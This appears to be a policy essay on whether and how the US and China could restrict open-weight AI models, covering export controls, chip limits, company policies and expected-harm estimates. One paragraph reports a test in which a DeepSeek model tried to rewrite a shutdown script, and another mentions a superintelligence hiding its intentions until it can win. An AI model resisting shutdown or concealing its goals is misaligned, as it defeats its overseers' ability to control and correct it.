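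Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios had run the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) only days before. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business often predicts its view. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

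The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that, once released, they are "beyond the original developer's control". It still opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but published weights cannot be recalled, so by the time harm has been demonstrated it is too late to withhold the model.

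The letter also advises organisations to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. If they follow that advice, most of them would lose little from a limit on only the most capable open-weight models. Defenders are the main exception, since an older model may miss flaws that an attacker finds with a newer one.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In his statement, Amodei called harmless open models a public good and agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that an attacker could move quickly while a defence took years. Anthropic wants compulsory safety tests for all models above a certain level of capability, open or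 closed, from any country.

The statement defends models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". That condition soon mattered, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about a month later, and Anthropic then found in its own tests that the model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A rule based on testing would now have to address the leading open-weight models.

### Rules that stop at the border

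An American law can stop Meta or Reflection AI from publishing a model, but it can't directly stop Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. The United States could ban its companies from using Chinese models, but Amodei points out that this would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

The legal tools are also weak. Stout explains that placing a foreign company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may send to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its published model. A ban on the files under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

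Even honest people don't always obey such rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools, and argues that restriction therefore pushes people towards unsupervised channels. The survey is fair evidence about office workers, who mostly want to finish their work, but it is little help in judging whether a ban would deter a would-be attacker.

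A national rule can still help, depending on which model it blocks. Blocking the release of an American model three months behind GLM-5.3 would leave every attacker's best option unchanged and take a choice away from honest users. If the model were as good as the best closed ones, blocking its release would keep that ability from attackers until a foreign developer caught up. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. That is roughly the longest delay an American rule could achieve by itself. At present the United States gets most of this delay without a law, because its leading companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons.

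### What China might do

The Chinese government could stop these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks they see advantages in openness, which puts Chinese technology into use around the world, attracts investors and staff to Chinese start-ups, and undercuts expensive American models. President Xi Jinping told a conference in July that countries should "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for security and control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

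Webster doubts that political dissent would change officials' minds, because China already identifies and watches people online so closely that a dissident with a private model would struggle to reach a large audience. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change them.

China showed signs of a stricter policy last summer, when its Commerce Ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China or remain unpublished. Such a law would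 be stricter than any now in force in America or Europe.

The draft export rules that two Chinese ministries published on 16 October would restrict publication much less. They would add 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports. They would prohibit exporting AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. But 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that companies making AI technology open source would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. The rules would not cover technology that is already public.

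The draft would also cover a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but not one that let foreigners use the model through an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. A Chinese developer might therefore face closer scrutiny for giving a restricted model to one foreign customer than for giving it to everybody. American export law has much the same flaw. CNAS may still be right that the draft is a sign of a move away from open weights, because the ministries could narrow the automatic licences later, and their explanation leaves unclear whether a technology on the prohibited list could get an automatic licence.

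The ministries had not issued a final list when EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) appeared on 22 October, and comments were due by 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register before sending any listed technology abroad, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Registration lets the government track these exports but doesn't prevent them.

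Chinese companies may restrict open-weight releases before their government does. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a service and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the company sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers and considers risks including cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm.

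A test by Concordia AI a week earlier shows why separate approvals make sense. In 40% of runs without the provider's filters, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down, compared with 12% with the filters on. People who download the weights get the model without those filters. The policy is limited because DeepSeek wrote it and can change it, and because part of the decision depends on a comparison with the strongest open-weight model already available, a baseline that keeps rising.

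### What both governments would want to prevent

Amodei thinks tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to a limited deal on biological weapons because it is in China's interest too. The Chinese Commerce Ministry gave this idea some support in October. Its spokesperson offered to talk with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it, and warned that malicious code tools in the hands of non-state groups could threaten everyone's security. Such offers require no concessions, and the ministry made this one alongside a set of export controls.

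Biology is a more promising subject than hacking for a deal between the United States and China. Both governments employ hackers and would give something up by agreeing to real limits on hacking tools, whereas neither could expect to keep an epidemic out of its own cities. An agreement on published weights would also be easier to check than most arms agreements. If a company in either country broke the rules by publishing a dangerous model, the other country's testers could download it and find out. That would be too late to stop the release, but governments would have more reason to prevent later ones if they expected to be caught.

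### Chips and rented computing

The United States also has some influence over foreign developers through the chips they use. Amodei supports tighter limits on chip sales to China, mainly because he fears what its government might do with more powerful AI. He argues that these limits would also slow the training of models that American law can't reach. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that.

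Chinese companies have partly avoided these limits by using chips in other countries. Stout recounts that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Since 19 November, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

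Suppose the best open-weight model is five months behind the closed ones at release, and a new one appears every six months. The average lag would be eight months. If a rule slowed releases to one a year, the average would rise to 11 months, giving defenders three more months. The gain would be smaller unless the rule also slowed Z.ai, DeepSeek and others.

Smugglers also get around chip limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, far too few to pre-train a leading model but plenty to fine-tune one. Stout thinks the controls are expensive and slow China without stopping it, while encouraging it to build its own chips. He cites a study which found that American export rules from 2007 at first cut Chinese imports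 of the listed goods, but also led the affected firms to do more research and file more patents.

Webster notes that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve all their users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware. Tighter limits on chips could therefore reduce the number of Chinese models and delay their release, but also give developers more reason to publish the weights of the models they build.

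### The case for waiting

Many supporters of open weights say that governments should act only on evidence of harm. The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar position, although he worries about powerful AI and doubts that open weights can last. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argues against spending effort on a ban now.

Alexander argues that governments resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first serious incident. Campaigning early is therefore worthwhile only when waiting for the first incident would be too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win, but not of hacking, where he expects billions of dollars of damage, some lawsuits and then a ban, long before the internet collapses. Waiting also gives supporters of open weights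 a chance to be proved right.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biology. Before AI makes attackers a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective. If an anthrax letter campaign then killed two people instead of one, he thinks governments would panic and ban everything. He also gives the best counterargument, that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attack between the two stages.

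The result depends on how many attempts fall in that interval. If they happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. If there were three serious attempts a decade and the interval lasted two years, the chance of no warning attempt would be about 55%. It would be 30% if AI doubled the rate of attempts, and less than 1% if AI multiplied the rate by ten. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent and more deadly, and thinks hacking alone would probably get governments' attention. But a small increase in attempts would not be enough to make his argument work, and many attempts fail without anyone noticing.

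### Counting expected deaths

The case for acting earlier rests on multiplying a small probability by a very large number of deaths. Suppose a developer publishes a model that can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, and this raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, close to the higher estimates of COVID-19's death toll. The table uses values between $1 million and $10 million per life.

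| Added chance of such a pandemic each year | Expected deaths a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.3 percentage points | 90,000 | $90 billion to $900 billion |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. In the bottom row, publishing the weights would have to raise output by between 0.08% and 0.75% to break even, compared with offering the same model through a service with good safeguards. That seems unlikely for a single model, since most customers could use the service. In the top row, the benefits could plausibly exceed the cost. The result therefore depends on the added chance of a pandemic, which nobody has measured. That chance depends mostly on how many people would try to cause one and be competent enough to succeed with help.

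If two other safeguards, screening DNA orders and filtering training data, together removed four fifths of the added risk, expected deaths would fall from 90,000 to 18,000.

Some people whose main fear is losing control of far more powerful AI would accept the release even if the figure were near the bottom row, because open weights let outside researchers study how to keep AI under control. If that research reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 expected lives a year, almost offsetting the deaths in the bottom row. The decision would then depend on a number that is even smaller and harder to estimate. The research benefit of open weights would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. People who reason this way generally still think publication becomes too dangerous at some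 point, such as when a model can greatly speed up research on new weapons.

### What a late ban leaves behind

Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting open weights is more reasonable for hacking than for biology. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so a dangerous trend should show up within a year or two, and most of the damage in the meantime will be financial. Old models also become less useful against organisations that keep their software patched, because defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. With biology, the first clear sign could be an epidemic, and an old model's advice about a disease would remain useful to attackers for as long as people lacked a vaccine or treatment.

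Alexander's argument also has a gap that a faster government reaction can't fix. A ban stops the publication of new models but leaves earlier ones available, so it has to come before a catastrophic model is published, which may be long before anyone uses it. Suppose someone downloads a model and takes 18 months to prepare a small attack, while a better open-weight model appears every four months. Four more will be public by the day of the attack, and others may follow while investigators work out what happened. If one of those four is the model that makes attackers a thousand times as effective, even a worldwide ban the day after the attack would be too late.

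Governments that prefer to wait could reduce this delay by choosing an earlier warning sign, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with an open-weight model clearly outperform those without one. Such a result would provide much of the same evidence as a first attack, without any deaths.
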